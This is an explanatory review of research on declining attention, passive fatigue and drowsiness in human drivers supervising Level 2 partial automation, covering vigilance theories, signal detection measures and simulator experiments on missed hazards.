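# Vigilance decrement, passive fatigue and drowsiness in drivers supervising partial automation

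## What must a driver supervising partial automation do, and how can attention fail over time?

Partial automation is a set of driver aids that steers a car and controls its speed at the same time, while the driver watches the road and corrects any error. SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, classifies it as Level 2 on a scale from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). Carmakers sell it mainly as a convenience. According to SAE International's magazine, SAE Update (2022), their advertising often promises less stress and relief from the monotony of driving. Researchers on driver vigilance study whether a person with little to do but watch still watches well after twenty minutes, an hour or three hours.

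### The supervisor's job

On a motorway, a Level 2 system keeps the car in its lane, holds a set speed and slows when the vehicle in front slows. Some systems also change lanes. Many countries approve these systems under the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024). The regulation makes the driver responsible for all vehicle control, which it defines to include monitoring the road, responding to events and planning manoeuvres as well as steering and speed. The driver must "permanently monitor the environment and vehicle/system performance". In practice, that means looking far ahead for stopped traffic, debris and roadworks, checking the mirrors, checking that the car is following the right line, and staying ready to brake or steer.

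At Level 3 (conditional automation), the car also monitors the road, and SAE International (2022) requires the person in the driver's seat to drive only when the system issues a takeover request. A Level 3 driver may therefore look away until then, but when a Level 2 driver looks away, nobody is watching for what the system has missed.

Level 2 drivers also used to have to hold the wheel. The latest systems allow hands-free driving, and Hussain, Large and Harvey note that legislation has begun to relax the hands-on requirement, which leaves drivers with little to do but watch. They rarely have to act on what they see. McWilliams and Ward (2021), in *Underload on the Road*, cite an analysis of a more highly automated car on public roads whose driver had to step in only once every 150 to 250 miles, or roughly every two to three and a half hours at 70 miles an hour.

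UNECE requires a system to tell the driver when it detects that it has reached its limits. It also requires manufacturers to document the limits that a system cannot detect, and the driver gets no warning when the system passes one of those. Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, use the term "silent failure" for any error without an explicit alert. The system may have malfunctioned, passed a limit it cannot detect, or misclassified something on the road, as in the 2016 Tesla crash in which the car failed to identify a truck. In a milder case, the car loses track of one edge of its lane and begins to follow some other marking. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, argue that at Level 2 silent failures are probably more common than failures with a warning.

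Noticing that the system has failed is harder than braking or steering, because a failed system and a working one can look alike for several seconds. When the car approaches the tail of a queue, for example, a car that will brake late behaves at first just like one that will not brake at all, and the display may show nothing wrong. At 120 km/h, a driver who waits three seconds to see whether the system will respond travels 100 metres in that time. Intervening at every doubt would defeat the purpose of the system, so the driver has to judge repeatedly whether this is one of the rare occasions when it is making a mistake.

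Cameras and wheel sensors offer only partial help here. UNECE requires the car to monitor hands and gaze, but acknowledges that current technology cannot directly assess cognitive disengagement: a driver can face the road, satisfy the camera and take in very little. (The rules are still changing. GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks vehicle regulation, lists an April 2026 proposal to amend the paragraphs on system boundaries and on detecting disengagement.)

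### Mackworth's clock

Psychologists first studied this kind of work because of wartime radar. British airmen patrolling the Bay of Biscay watched their screens for the blips of German submarines, and although they were well trained and motivated, they missed more blips the longer they watched. In 1943 Norman Mackworth began work on the problem for the Royal Air Force. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes the test he built to imitate the radar. For two hours, the observer watched a pointer like a clock hand move in regular steps over a plain white background. Occasionally, without warning, the pointer made a double jump, which the observer had to report.

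In the results Mackworth published in 1948, accuracy fell by about 10 percent within the first half hour and then declined more slowly for the rest of the watch, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a US National Research Council volume. Psychologists named this decline the vigilance decrement. Mackworth also found that a half-hour break or a telephone call in the middle of the session reduced or eliminated it, as did telling observers how they were doing. Urging them to pay close attention had no effect, according to *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research.

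Later work found that most of the loss occurred earlier. W. H. Teichner's 1974 review of many different watching tasks, cited in the National Research Council chapter, found that at least half of the final loss occurred in the first 15 minutes and all of it within 20 to 35 minutes. In especially demanding tasks, the decline began within the first few minutes. These figures are group averages, and Hemmerich and colleagues point out that individual results rarely follow the smooth average curve, so the figures can't reliably predict when a particular driver's attention will decline.

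Researchers disagree about how far the vigilance decrement found in laboratory tasks applies to driving. The psychologist Peter Hancock has argued that the decrement is largely a product of the laboratory, where an experimenter imposes a pointless watch on someone who did not choose it. Hemmerich and colleagues reply that similar failures occur in surveillance, military monitoring and automated driving. The signals also differ, because the double jump in Mackworth's clock test was over at once, whereas a stationary lorry stays in view and looks larger as the car approaches. Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that signals which persist in this way produce no decrement in detections. Slower responses may matter more for drivers than missed signals, however, because a driver who eventually sees the lorry may still see it too late. Response times also lengthen over a watch, and in a 1958 experiment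 by P. D. McCormack they rose over 40 to 50 minutes and recovered after an interruption.

### Decrement, passive fatigue, drowsiness, distraction

Vigilance decrement, passive fatigue, drowsiness and distraction are often conflated in writing on partial automation. A **vigilance decrement** is a pattern in performance in which people detect less or respond more slowly the longer they spend on a watching task. Passive fatigue, drowsiness and distraction are conditions of the driver. Any of them could produce this pattern, so the pattern alone doesn't identify the cause.

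**Passive fatigue** is tiredness and loss of engagement after a long task that requires little action. McWilliams and Ward contrast it with active fatigue, which comes from demanding tasks, such as steering through heavy traffic in the rain for hours. Theories of vigilance address why undemanding tasks are tiring.

**Drowsiness** is the drive toward sleep. It depends mainly on lost sleep and the time of day, and monotony reveals or deepens it. Hemmerich and colleagues distinguish arousal, a general readiness to react, from vigilance, which is directed at something in particular. A drowsy driver has too little arousal, but a driver with plenty of arousal can still direct none of it at the road.

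That last case is **distraction**, in which attention has gone to a phone, a passenger or the driver's own thoughts. It can happen in the first minute. When attention goes to the driver's own thoughts, this is called mind-wandering, and it is hard to tell from passive fatigue in practice. McWilliams and Ward reviewed 20 articles on automated driving, of which 11 named mind-wandering, passive fatigue or both as the cause of poorer vigilance. They found that researchers attributed much the same results to either.

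An imagined drive may help to distinguish vigilance decrement, passive fatigue, distraction and drowsiness. A well-rested woman joins an empty motorway at ten in the morning and switches on her Level 2 system. Twenty-five minutes later she feels fresh, but when a van ahead brakes she reacts half a second later than she would have at the start, a vigilance decrement she doesn't notice. After an hour she is listless and has stopped checking the mirrors, though she could not fall asleep if she tried. This is passive fatigue, and twenty minutes of manual driving through a town relieves it. Back on the motorway her phone buzzes and she reads the message for four seconds. She is alert and interested but has her eyes off the road, so this is only distraction. She drives home at one in the morning after a long day. Her eyelids are heavy before she reaches the slip road, so time at the task did not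 cause this drowsiness. Forty minutes of smooth automated cruising make it worse and bore her as well, and she picks up the phone to keep herself awake. Now all four states may be present, and a researcher who recorded only her late braking could not tell which of them caused it.

### The measures

No instrument measures any of these conditions directly. Researchers combine questionnaires, which are cheap but depend on the driver's own judgement, with recordings and tests that track changes more closely.

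| Measure | What the researcher does | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karolinska Sleepiness Scale (KSS) | Asks for a rating from 1 (very alert) to 9 (fighting sleep) | How sleepy the driver feels, and the trend over a drive | Whether the driver would miss a hazard; the question may itself rouse the driver |
| PERCLOS | Films the eyes and computes the share of time the lids are mostly closed | Advancing drowsiness, without disturbing the driver | Inattention with open eyes |
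| Slow rolling eye movements | Records slow sideways drifts of the eyes, usually with electrodes | That sleep is close | Boredom or distraction in a driver who is wide awake |
| Psychomotor vigilance task (PVT) | Has the person stop a timer that starts at random moments, typically for up to ten minutes | Loss of alertness, above all from lost sleep; responses of half a second or more usually count as lapses | How well the person was watching the road, since the test normally takes place before or after the drive |
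| EEG alpha and theta power | Measures brain rhythms of about 8–12 and 4–8 cycles a second through the scalp | Moment-to-moment changes that often accompany sleepiness or lapses | Which condition caused the change; head movements also spoil the signal |
| Detection response task (DRT) | Has the driver press a button at each small light, tone or vibration, every few seconds | Changes in response speed and hits during the drive | Why responses slowed, which researchers dispute |
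| NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) | Asks about mental, physical and time demand, effort, performance and frustration | How demanding the drive felt as a whole | When the demand changed, or whether vigilance fell |
| Dundee Stress State Questionnaire (DSSQ) | Asks about engagement, distress and worry, before and after | Loss of engagement, the usual mark of passive fatigue | The course of that loss during the drive |

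Some experimenters stage a hazard, such as a parked van that pulls out, and time the driver's response. This measure is the most directly relevant to safety, but frequent hazards keep drivers alert, a single hazard yields little data, and the method is too dangerous on public roads. McWilliams and Ward recommend combining several measures. Of the 20 articles they reviewed, 17 used more than one, but only nine paired questionnaires from before or after the drive with measurements made during it.

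### What a missed signal means

A driver who catches fewer hazards late in a drive may have become worse at telling hazards from harmless events, or she may tell them apart as well as ever but require more evidence before she acts. Signal detection theory, which psychologists brought into vigilance research in the early 1960s, offers a way to distinguish between these explanations.

The theory treats every event on the road as giving the driver some amount of evidence for danger. Harmless events give less on average and hazards more, but the two bell curves overlap, and the driver responds whenever the evidence passes a line that she has set. Two proportions are enough to locate the curves and the line. The hit rate, H, is the share of hazards to which she responds. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of harmless events to which she responds. The function z converts a proportion into a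 distance from the centre of a standard bell curve, in standard deviations, so that z(50%) is 0, z(95%) is 1.645 and z(2%) is −2.054. Then:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −0.5[z(H) + z(F)]

Sensitivity, d', is the distance between the two curves. The criterion, c, gives the position of the line relative to the midpoint between them, and a higher value means greater reluctance to respond. For a driver who starts with 95% hits and 2% false alarms, d' is 1.645 + 2.054 = 3.70 and c is −0.5 × (1.645 − 2.054) = 0.20. Later her hits fall to about 85%, and everything depends on what the false alarms have done:

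| | Hits | False alarms | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the drive | 95% | 2% | 3.70 | 0.20 |
| Later, false alarms unchanged | 85% | 2% | 3.09 | 0.51 |
| Later, false alarms also down | 85% | 0.5% | 3.61 | 0.77 |
| Later, no response to anything for a tenth of the time | 85.5% | 1.8% | 3.16 | 0.52 |

If the false-alarm rate stays at 2%, the drop in hits reflects poorer discrimination. The criterion also rises, but only because the curves have moved closer together, which shifts the midpoint from which it is measured. If the false-alarm rate falls to 0.5%, discrimination has barely changed and the driver has become much more reluctant to respond. Over 200 harmless events, these rates amount to four false alarms and one, so the diagnosis depends on a difference of three brake presses. An experiment that stages one hazard per driver cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

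Laboratory researchers have argued for sixty years over whether people detect fewer signals late in a watch because they become less sensitive to them or because they adopt a stricter criterion for reporting them. In 1963 Broadbent and Margaret Gregory attributed the change to a stricter criterion, while Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor, using a different task, found a loss of sensitivity. A 1995 meta-analysis by Judi See and colleagues, covering 138 experimental conditions, found lower sensitivity at the end of the watch in the great majority of them. David Thomson and colleagues objected in 2016 that many modern tasks are so easy that false alarms start near zero and cannot fall much further, which makes a stricter criterion look like a loss of sensitivity. *The vigilance decrement* accepts part of that criticism but finds that Thomson and colleagues overlooked much of the earlier evidence.

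The last row of the table shows the reviewers' third possibility, which is the closest to a dozing driver. For a tenth of the time this driver responds to nothing, because she has nodded off or is looking elsewhere; the rest of the time she performs as she did at the start. Hits and false alarms both fall by a tenth, and the formulas return almost the same figures as for a driver whose discrimination has worsened throughout. When Rafael Román-Caballero and colleagues reanalysed a large laboratory data set in 2022 with a method that estimates such lapses separately, they found evidence for lapses instead of a loss of sensitivity.

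## Why would watching a steady system wear attention down?

Psychologists have given two opposite answers. Underload theorists hold that watching gives a person too little to do, so attention slackens or drifts. Overload theorists hold that watching is hard work, which nobody can keep up for long without a rest. The dispute matters to car designers because the answer determines whether a driver needs more to do or less.

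### Too little to do

The oldest underload account attributes the decline in attention to low arousal. A monotonous watch provides little stimulation, and the repetition dampens activity in the brainstem and thalamus, deep parts of the brain that help keep the rest alert. The watcher then reacts more slowly and begins to miss signals. Some physiological evidence supports this account. Mackworth found in 1950 that amphetamine lessened the decline, and *Psychophysiological investigation of vigilance decrement* (Pattyn, Neyt and colleagues, 2008) found that heart rate and breathing declined along with performance.

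However, Roy Davies and Raja Parasuraman pointed out in 1982 that heart rate and skin conductance do not reliably track detection across experiments. A 2023 review, *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance*, makes the more basic objection that falling arousal cannot explain why people find watching effortful, tiring and stressful. Under-stimulation should make people sleepy, but many watchers feel strained.

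Ian Robertson, Tom Manly and colleagues offered a different underload account in 1997. Helton, Hollander and colleagues set out to test it in *Signal Regularity and the Mindlessness Model of Vigilance* (2005), where they describe it as a "mindless" withdrawal of effort from the watch. The account assumes a supervisory system in the mind that keeps attention on the current task. Busy tasks help that system because each new event pulls attention back. When events are rare, the watcher has to sustain attention without that help, and control weakens. The watcher then carries on by habit and fails to notice a rare signal. A driver in this condition might keep glancing between road and mirror without noticing that the car is following the wrong lane marking.

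Robertson's group studied such lapses with the Sustained Attention to Response Task (SART), which reverses the response rule of Mackworth's clock. The person presses a key for every ordinary item and must hold back when the rare target appears. Pressing soon becomes a habit, so a press on the target suggests that the person was responding out of habit, although someone who is merely rushing makes the same error.

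Jonathan Smallwood and Jonathan Schooler argued in 2006 that attention withdrawn from a task goes to the person's own thoughts, which use the same mental capacity as the task. On this account, a driver who is planning a kitchen has less capacity left for the road, even if she is wide awake. Hemmerich and colleagues compare the change to a switch from exploiting a known task to exploring for something better, which is often sensible when the task offers nothing new.

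People do report more unrelated thoughts as a watch goes on. *Advances in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026), an editorial introducing a collection of new studies, describes work by Schwartzman and colleagues in which these thoughts became more frequent as performance declined, even over short periods. This doesn't establish which causes which, since thoughts may wander because control of attention has already weakened. The theory also needs something else to explain why minds wander more later in a watch, since they can wander from the first minute.

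### Too much for too long

In *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (2008), Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews argued that watching is demanding because a watcher must judge one event after another without knowing when or where a signal will come. Each judgement draws on a limited supply of processing capacity, which needs rest to recover. The watcher gets no rest, so the supply runs down and the watcher becomes worse at telling signals from harmless events. The effort of carrying on also becomes unpleasant.

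Helton and Russell (2015) specify that the resources in resource theory are particular executive processes, closely related to working memory, the ability to hold information in mind for a few seconds. These processes are distinct from willpower, so a driver could be fully determined to watch and still watch less well after half an hour.

Warm and his co-authors reviewed evidence from four areas. In comparisons between tasks, performance declined more when people had to judge each event against a remembered standard than when the display showed everything they needed. (A driver can see a lorry drifting over the centre line, but has to remember how the car braked at the last queue to notice that it is now braking later.) People rated the workload of watching as high. Blood flow to the brain, measured by ultrasound, slowed as detection worsened. Watchers also became less engaged and more distressed,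 especially when the task was difficult. Grier and colleagues (2003) had earlier used ratings of workload and stress to test the mindlessness account, and concluded that vigilance was effortful.

Two other kinds of experiment support the overload theory. In one series, Helton and Russell had people watch for a letter O among Ds and reversed Ds while remembering words or positions, and the decrement grew with the load on memory. *Natural scene stimuli and lapses of sustained attention* reports an experiment that used varied natural scenes to test whether the decrement was due to dull laboratory displays. Participants described the task as demanding and stayed actively engaged, but their performance still declined.

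High ratings of effort and stress are strong evidence against falling arousal as the explanation, but much weaker evidence against mind-wandering, because watching something dull while wanting to think about something else is also effortful and unpleasant. The idea of a resource is also vague. Hemmerich and colleagues note that theorists often leave it abstract, so the only sign that the resource has run down may be the decline it is supposed to explain. Some researchers have tried to give it a physical basis in glucose and in glycogen, an energy reserve in the brain's supporting cells, but nobody has yet shown that either causes the decrement.

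Recovery can also be too quick to fit easily with depletion. A telephone call helped Mackworth's observers, though it was hardly rest. *The vigilance decrement* describes another early experiment in which people watched a clock like Mackworth's and also pressed a button for occasional flashes of light. Interruptions of 30 seconds every five minutes markedly reduced both the missed signals and the slowing of responses. *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement* (2016) reports that the prospect of money helps as well. A resource theorist can reply that the supply refills quickly, or that a motivated person draws on a reserve, but either reply makes it harder to say what result would count against depletion.

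Resource theory is most open to challenge on sensitivity, because it predicts that d' should fall as a watcher's capacity to discriminate runs down. In 2016, David Thomson and colleagues disputed the main evidence for depletion by questioning whether true losses of sensitivity were common. Fraulini and colleagues defended resource theory in a detailed reply in 2017. Lupiáñez and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis by Jason McCarley and colleagues that found changes in bias, lapses and guessing over a watch, but none in sensitivity. That result fits underload theory better, at least for the task McCarley's group used.

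### A fixed supply and a failing guard

Thomson, Derek Besner and Daniel Smilek tried to combine the two views in *A Resource-Control Account of Sustained Attention* (2015). They assume that the supply of attention stays the same throughout a watch, and that mind-wandering is the mind's default state, so unrelated thoughts always compete for a share of attention. Executive control keeps those thoughts out by holding the task's goal in mind. As control weakens over time, the thoughts take up more attention and leave less for the task.

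An example with invented numbers shows how this can explain results that seemed to require depletion. Suppose a driver always has 100 units of attention, and her thoughts take 10 units at the start of the drive and 40 after 45 minutes. If watching the system needs 50 units, the 60 she has left at the end are enough. If fog or heavy traffic raises the need to 80, her performance suffers once her thoughts take more than 20. Her performance therefore declines sooner when the watch is harder, even though her total attention stays the same.

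The distinctive claim is that executive control declines during a watch, and early tests went against it. One group found no change in control over time, although it used a test that rarely produces a vigilance decrement. Another group wore out people's executive control before a watch began and found that they performed no worse than other participants.

Luna, Tortajada and colleagues (2022), in *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement*, looked for both declines in the same session. They reanalysed data from 617 people (589 after exclusions) who had worked for 33 minutes without a break. On most trials, participants saw five arrows in a row and reported the direction of the middle one. People are slower and make more errors when the outer arrows point the other way, and a larger penalty means they are worse at ignoring distractions. On other trials, participants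 had to press a different key when the middle arrow was shifted slightly up or down, or stop a running counter when one appeared. The penalty grew over the session while vigilance fell, as the theory requires. But the correlations between the two declines were small, and the measure of each person's change in control was unreliable, so the result is better evidence about the group than about any individual.

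It is still unclear why control over attention would weaken. If control gets tired, the theory still relies on depletion, but of control rather than attention. Thomson and colleagues suggest instead that people settle into less effortful strategies once they learn how rare the signals are, though Hemmerich and colleagues find this explanation rather abstract.

Opportunity-cost theorists attribute the decline to motivation. In their view, people continually weigh the value of carrying on against that of doing something else, usually without being aware of it. After a hundred uneventful miles, a driver seems to gain almost nothing from another minute of watching, while the phone on the passenger seat is as interesting as before. This would explain why payment and interest help. Lupiáñez and colleagues conclude that no single theory accounts for the whole phenomenon. They have some stake in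 the question, since Smilek helped to devise the resource-control theory and the other two worked on Luna's test of it, but the variety of the findings supports their conclusion.

### Two theories made for drivers

In *Active and passive fatigue states* (2001), Paula Desmond and Peter Hancock observed that most fatigue research had dealt with active fatigue, which affects people who have to respond for long periods, as ordinary drivers do. Passive fatigue, they wrote, develops over hours of "doing what appears to be nothing at all." They predicted that automation would change the kind of fatigue drivers suffer, since they would no longer tire from controlling the car but might tire from having no part in it.

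This distinction is useful for classifying situations, but it explains little about what happens inside the driver. The timescale is also odd for a state described as closely linked to vigilance, since laboratory decrements appear within half an hour. Dyani Saxby's later simulator experiments looked for passive fatigue in drives of 10 to 50 minutes. As a mechanism, McWilliams and Ward propose that holding attention on an undemanding task still uses up attentional resources, which is Warm's overload theory in a different setting. Researchers who agree that supervising drivers suffer from "underload" may therefore mean different things by it, either that the drivers have lost interest or that they have used up their attentional resources.

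In *Attention and automation* (2002), Mark Young and Neville Stanton propose a different explanation, malleable attentional resources theory, in which a person's capacity for attention shrinks to fit a low demand. Applied research had usually assumed that this capacity stays fixed during a task. If it did, automation would always help a driver in an emergency, because the less capacity she was using, the more she would have in reserve.

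Suppose that ordinary driving takes 60 units of attention and the driver has 80 available. When the car takes over steering and speed, the demand drops to 20. If her capacity stayed at 80, she would have 60 units to spare. But if it has shrunk to 40, she has only 20 to spare and cannot handle a sudden failure that needs 70 in total, which she could have handled while driving by hand. Young and Stanton regard this as the theory's most important prediction. The driver need not be sleepy, distracted or worn out, and she may not notice anything wrong until demand rises.

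To test whether capacity shrinks, they gave drivers a visual secondary task and calculated an attention ratio:

attention ratio = number of correct answers ÷ total time spent looking at the secondary task

A driver who gives 30 correct answers in 60 seconds of looking scores 0.50, and one who needs 90 seconds scores 0.33. Young and Stanton found that this ratio fell along with mental workload and took this as evidence that capacity had shrunk. A simpler possibility is that drivers spend more time on each answer when the car is steering, because they can look away for longer and have less reason to hurry. That would lower the ratio even if their capacity were intact, so the ratio alone can't show that capacity shrank.

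Young and Stanton also pointed to simulator experiments from the 1990s in which drivers coped worse with automation failures than drivers in manual control did. These results fit most rival theories too, and a driver who is already steering can respond sooner for reasons unrelated to attention. Young and Stanton also don't say how quickly capacity shrinks or returns. Their theory concerns the level of demand, so it could be right even if a driver were no worse in the fortieth minute than in the fifth.

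If a driver's attentional capacity shrinks when the car takes over, a common way of measuring workload becomes unreliable. Researchers often treat good performance on a second task, such as the detection response task, as a sign of spare capacity. This inference holds only if total capacity stays constant. Otherwise, a slower response during automation could mean either that supervising is harder than driving or that it is so easy that the driver's capacity has shrunk.

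### The inverted U

Many writers reconcile underload and overload with an upside-down U curve that plots performance against demand. In this account, people perform badly with too little to do, well with a moderate amount and badly again with too much. McWilliams and Ward place passive fatigue on the low-demand side of the curve and active fatigue on the high-demand side.

The curve descends from work by Robert Yerkes and John Dodson in 1908, and psychologists have long used it to relate performance to arousal. One explanation of its shape is that arousal increases attentional resources but reduces working memory, and that a task needs both. As a simple illustration, let arousal, *a*, run from 0 to 1, let attentional resources equal *a* and working memory 1 − *a*, and let performance depend on the two multiplied together:

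performance = *a*(1 − *a*)

This gives 0.09 when *a* is 0.1, 0.25 when it is 0.5, and 0.09 again when it is 0.9. Young and Stanton admit that there was "precious little theory" behind the same curve when plotted against mental workload, and they meant their own theory to provide some. In their account, performance is poor at low workload because capacity shrinks, and at high workload because demand exceeds capacity.

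Arousal and workload are also different things. A driver in heavy traffic at two in the morning can be nearly asleep and still have too much to do. A single curve can't describe that driver's state because it treats arousal and workload as one variable.

The main weakness of the inverted U is that it can fit almost any result, because researchers seldom say in advance where the peak lies. If drivers do worse with automation than without it, researchers can say that automation underloaded them. If drivers do better, researchers can say that manual driving overloaded them, and if there is no difference, that the two conditions lie on opposite sides of the peak. They can also explain the effect of an added quiz as relief from underload if it helps and as overload if it harms. Even with three levels of demand, the curve rules out only results in which the middle level comes out worst, so four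 of the six possible rankings would support it.

A fair test would need at least three levels of demand, an independent measure of demand, and a prediction of the best level before anyone drives. Laboratory results are mixed. Hemmerich and colleagues cite one study in which performance declined under low and high mental load but held up under an intermediate load, and say that others have not always reproduced the pattern. The curve also doesn't include time, so to explain a decline over 45 minutes, a researcher has to add that the driver moves left along it during the drive, and then explain why.

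Loosely stated theories are an old problem in this field. *The vigilance decrement* quotes reviewers who complained in 1962 that "casualness of formulation" made existing theories difficult to test.

### What each theory predicts for a 45-minute drive

Suppose a driver in an experiment supervises a Level 2 car for 45 minutes on a quiet motorway. Every few minutes a hazard appears that the car will not handle. Harmless events that look a little like the hazard also appear, so that the researcher can count false alarms as well as hits. The theories predict different results, but their originators did not state every prediction, so some of the entries below are inferences.

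| Theory | Sensitivity and criterion | What the driver reports | A harder watching task | An added secondary task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling arousal | Slower and fewer responses of every kind | Sleepiness and boredom, little strain | Helps, if it is stimulating | Helps |
| Mindlessness and mind-wandering | Lapses, in which hits and false alarms fall together | Boredom and unrelated thoughts | Helps, if it holds attention | Helps, especially if it directs attention to the road |
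| Resource depletion | Sensitivity falls | High workload and growing distress | Steeper decline | Steeper decline, especially if the task is visual or loads memory |
| Resource-control | Growing lapses; sensitivity may also appear to fall | More unrelated thoughts as the drive goes on | Earlier and steeper decline | Depends on whether it displaces daydreams or the watch itself |
| Passive fatigue | No clear prediction | Loss of engagement | Helps, if the driver has more to do | Helps, if it is active |
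| Malleable resources | No clear prediction; poor response to sudden demands, perhaps from early on | Low workload | Helps, up to a point | Helps, up to a point |

The column on a harder watching task shows one of the clearest differences between the theories. Depletion theorists expect more demand to make the decline worse, while most underload theorists expect it to help. Eric Greenlee and colleagues have increased demand in a driving simulator by making hazards harder to watch for. A steeper decline would favour depletion but would not exclude resource-control, which also implies one.

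Sensitivity should be informative too, but it is hard to measure on motorways. Mishler and Chen, in *Boring but Demanding* (2023), distinguish between tasks in which people must tell signals apart from a defined set of harmless events and tasks in which they only respond when something happens. Real driving is mostly the second kind, so there is no count of harmless events from which to calculate a false-alarm rate. The pace of events may also matter, as some early investigators suggested that people mainly become more cautious about responding when events come slowly and lose sensitivity when they come fast. Hazards are rare on a quiet motorway, but it is hard to say which pattern applies because the driver might treat every brake light as an event to be judged, or hardly any.

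Adding a secondary task seems to directly test whether drivers are underloaded or overloaded, and Mishler and Chen used spoken questions to do this. They reasoned that questions about the road should help most if drivers are underloaded, because these questions are more engaging, and harm most if drivers are overloaded, because drivers need their eyes both to answer them and to monitor. General-knowledge questions should have a smaller effect in either case.

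Overload theorists could accept that a brief spoken quiz helps drivers. Many of them accept Christopher Wickens's multiple resources theory, which divides attention into separate pools for seeing and hearing, for verbal and spatial material, and for perceiving and responding. On this theory, a driver can answer a spoken quiz largely with attention that watching the road doesn't use. A short quiz may also act as a break, much as the telephone call did for Mackworth's observers. A continuous task that fills working memory or takes the eyes off the road would be a harder test for underload theorists, because they would have to say how much stimulation is too much.

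### Did the experimenter cause the decrement?

Hancock (2013), in *In Search of Vigilance*, disputes the assumption in all these theories that the decrement is a failing in the watcher. In his view, someone else decides what counts as a signal, orders the watch and scores the result. A sensible person left alone would look at an empty display for a while and then turn to something more useful, but in the laboratory this adjustment is scored as a fall in performance. Hancock calls the decrement iatrogenic, a medical term for illness caused by treatment, and suggests that psychologists should think of it as an increase in "invigilance." He also attributes the stress of a long vigil to being compelled to watch, and he wants designers to take the blame that usually falls on operators.

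Judi See answers the historical part of Hancock's argument in *Vigilance* (2014), a review for Sandia National Laboratories. People first noticed the problem in combat, before the laboratory work began. But Hancock can accept that, because wartime radar operators were also ordered to watch screens that somebody else had designed. Studies using natural scenes do not refute his argument either. Their participants had more to look at than Mackworth's observers, but an experimenter had still told them to keep looking.

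Hemmerich and colleagues answer Hancock with evidence from automated driving, but much of it comes from simulators, where an experimenter again assigns the monitoring task. Of the 20 articles on driver vigilance that McWilliams and Ward reviewed, 18 used simulators and two used real roads. Private drivers choose their journeys, can switch the system off and may be hurt if they miss something. These differences might protect them from the decrement or only delay it.

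Hancock objects to the watch that laboratory studies impose on their participants. A manufacturer and a regulator impose the same watch on a Level 2 driver, for months or years. If he is right, the driver is in no less danger, but urging her to concentrate is the wrong remedy and the system should give her a different job. His later article, *On The Nature Of Vigilance* (Hancock, 2017), calls vigilance increasingly important because of automation, so he presumably expects the problem to arise outside the laboratory too.

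His doubts affect how far the older research applies to drivers. Cabrall and colleagues (2016) compared the classic vigilance tasks with the tasks researchers had given drivers and found little overlap. Experimenters also gave different instructions in simulators than on real roads. Mackworth's figures are therefore a poor guide to how many stopped lorries a supervising driver will miss.

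## Do supervising drivers miss more hazards as the minutes pass?

Supervising drivers miss more hazards over time in a driving simulator when the hazards appear often and briefly. Eric Greenlee, Patricia DeLucia and David Newton found that drivers detected hazards less reliably as the drive went on in three experiments using the same task. Other researchers have used easier hazards, or signals unrelated to safety, and have often found that drivers grew tired or distracted without performing measurably worse.

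### The stopped-car task

Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, asked drivers (22, according to McWilliams and Ward) to supervise a simulated Level 2 car for 40 minutes and watch for hazards the car could not detect. The drivers detected far fewer hazards as the drive went on, and took longer to respond to those they did detect. They also rated the task as demanding and stressful, and found it hard to stay engaged.

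For their next experiment, published in 2019, the three researchers recruited 60 licensed drivers, mostly students aged about 20. The simulated car travelled at 60 miles an hour along a straight rural road in fog. Every few seconds, a stationary car appeared at a junction 53 metres ahead for about a third of a second. Most of these cars were clear of the road, but about one in 19 stuck out 38 centimetres into the driver's lane. The driver had to press a button on the steering wheel for those and ignore the others.

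The researchers varied the difficulty in two ways. Half the drivers met a stopped car every two seconds and half met one every four seconds. Within each half, the cars alternated sides of the road for 15 drivers, who therefore knew where the next one would be, and appeared on a random side for the other 15. All the drivers handed over their watches and phones, and none knew how long the drive would last.

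Rice University, where DeLucia works, reported that accuracy fell by between 7 and 21 percent over the 40 minutes. Even in the first ten minutes, the best success rate was about 88 percent. A driver in one of the slower groups met eight hazards in that time, so missing one would give a rate of about 88 percent.

Nearly all of the fall in detection came between the first ten minutes and the second. Detection did not change reliably after that, so a driver in this experiment was about as likely to miss a hazard after 15 minutes as after 35. This timing agrees with Teichner's review of laboratory vigilance tasks.

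### Poorer discrimination, more caution or lapses?

In the 2018 experiment, hits fell while false alarms stayed level. In signal detection terms, this suggests that drivers got worse at telling dangerous cars from harmless ones. In the 2019 experiment, false alarms fell along with hits, so drivers had also become more reluctant to press the button.

The drivers' training may explain some of this reluctance. In a four-minute practice drive, one car in ten was dangerous, roughly twice the rate in the main drive, so drivers may have started out pressing too readily and then adjusted. Greenlee and his co-authors accept that this may explain the change in caution, but argue that it can't explain the whole result because sensitivity also fell. The fall in sensitivity was the weaker effect, though: by their measure of effect size, time on the task accounted for about 6 percent of the relevant variation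 in sensitivity and 17 percent in caution.

Lapses of attention are a third possibility, since they also lower both hits and false alarms. The 2019 results fit lapses about as well as they fit a steady loss of discrimination.

The third experiment gives better evidence of a loss of discrimination. *Driver Vigilance Decrement is More Severe During Automated Driving than Manual Driving* (Greenlee, Delucia and Newton, 2024) compared people who supervised the car for 40 minutes with people who drove it by hand. Scanlon, Küppers and colleagues (2025) report in *Mind the road* that hits fell in both conditions, but only the supervising drivers became worse at telling dangerous cars from safe ones and gave more false alarms over time. Drivers who grew more cautious about responding, or who lapsed and didn't respond at all, would not give more false alarms. The increase could come from drivers who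 had stopped looking properly and sometimes guessed, or from drivers who could no longer tell the cars apart.

Jalal Eddine, Mulatti and Biondi (2024), in *On investigating drivers' attention allocation during partially-automated driving*, describe the same experiment differently, reporting that the manual drivers' performance did not change. The experiment's title favours Scanlon's version, since a decrement can be "more severe" under automation only if manual driving produces one too. If people who steer also detect fewer hazards as the 40 minutes pass, then some of the decline in all three experiments comes from judging a long series of parked cars, and automation causes only the rest.

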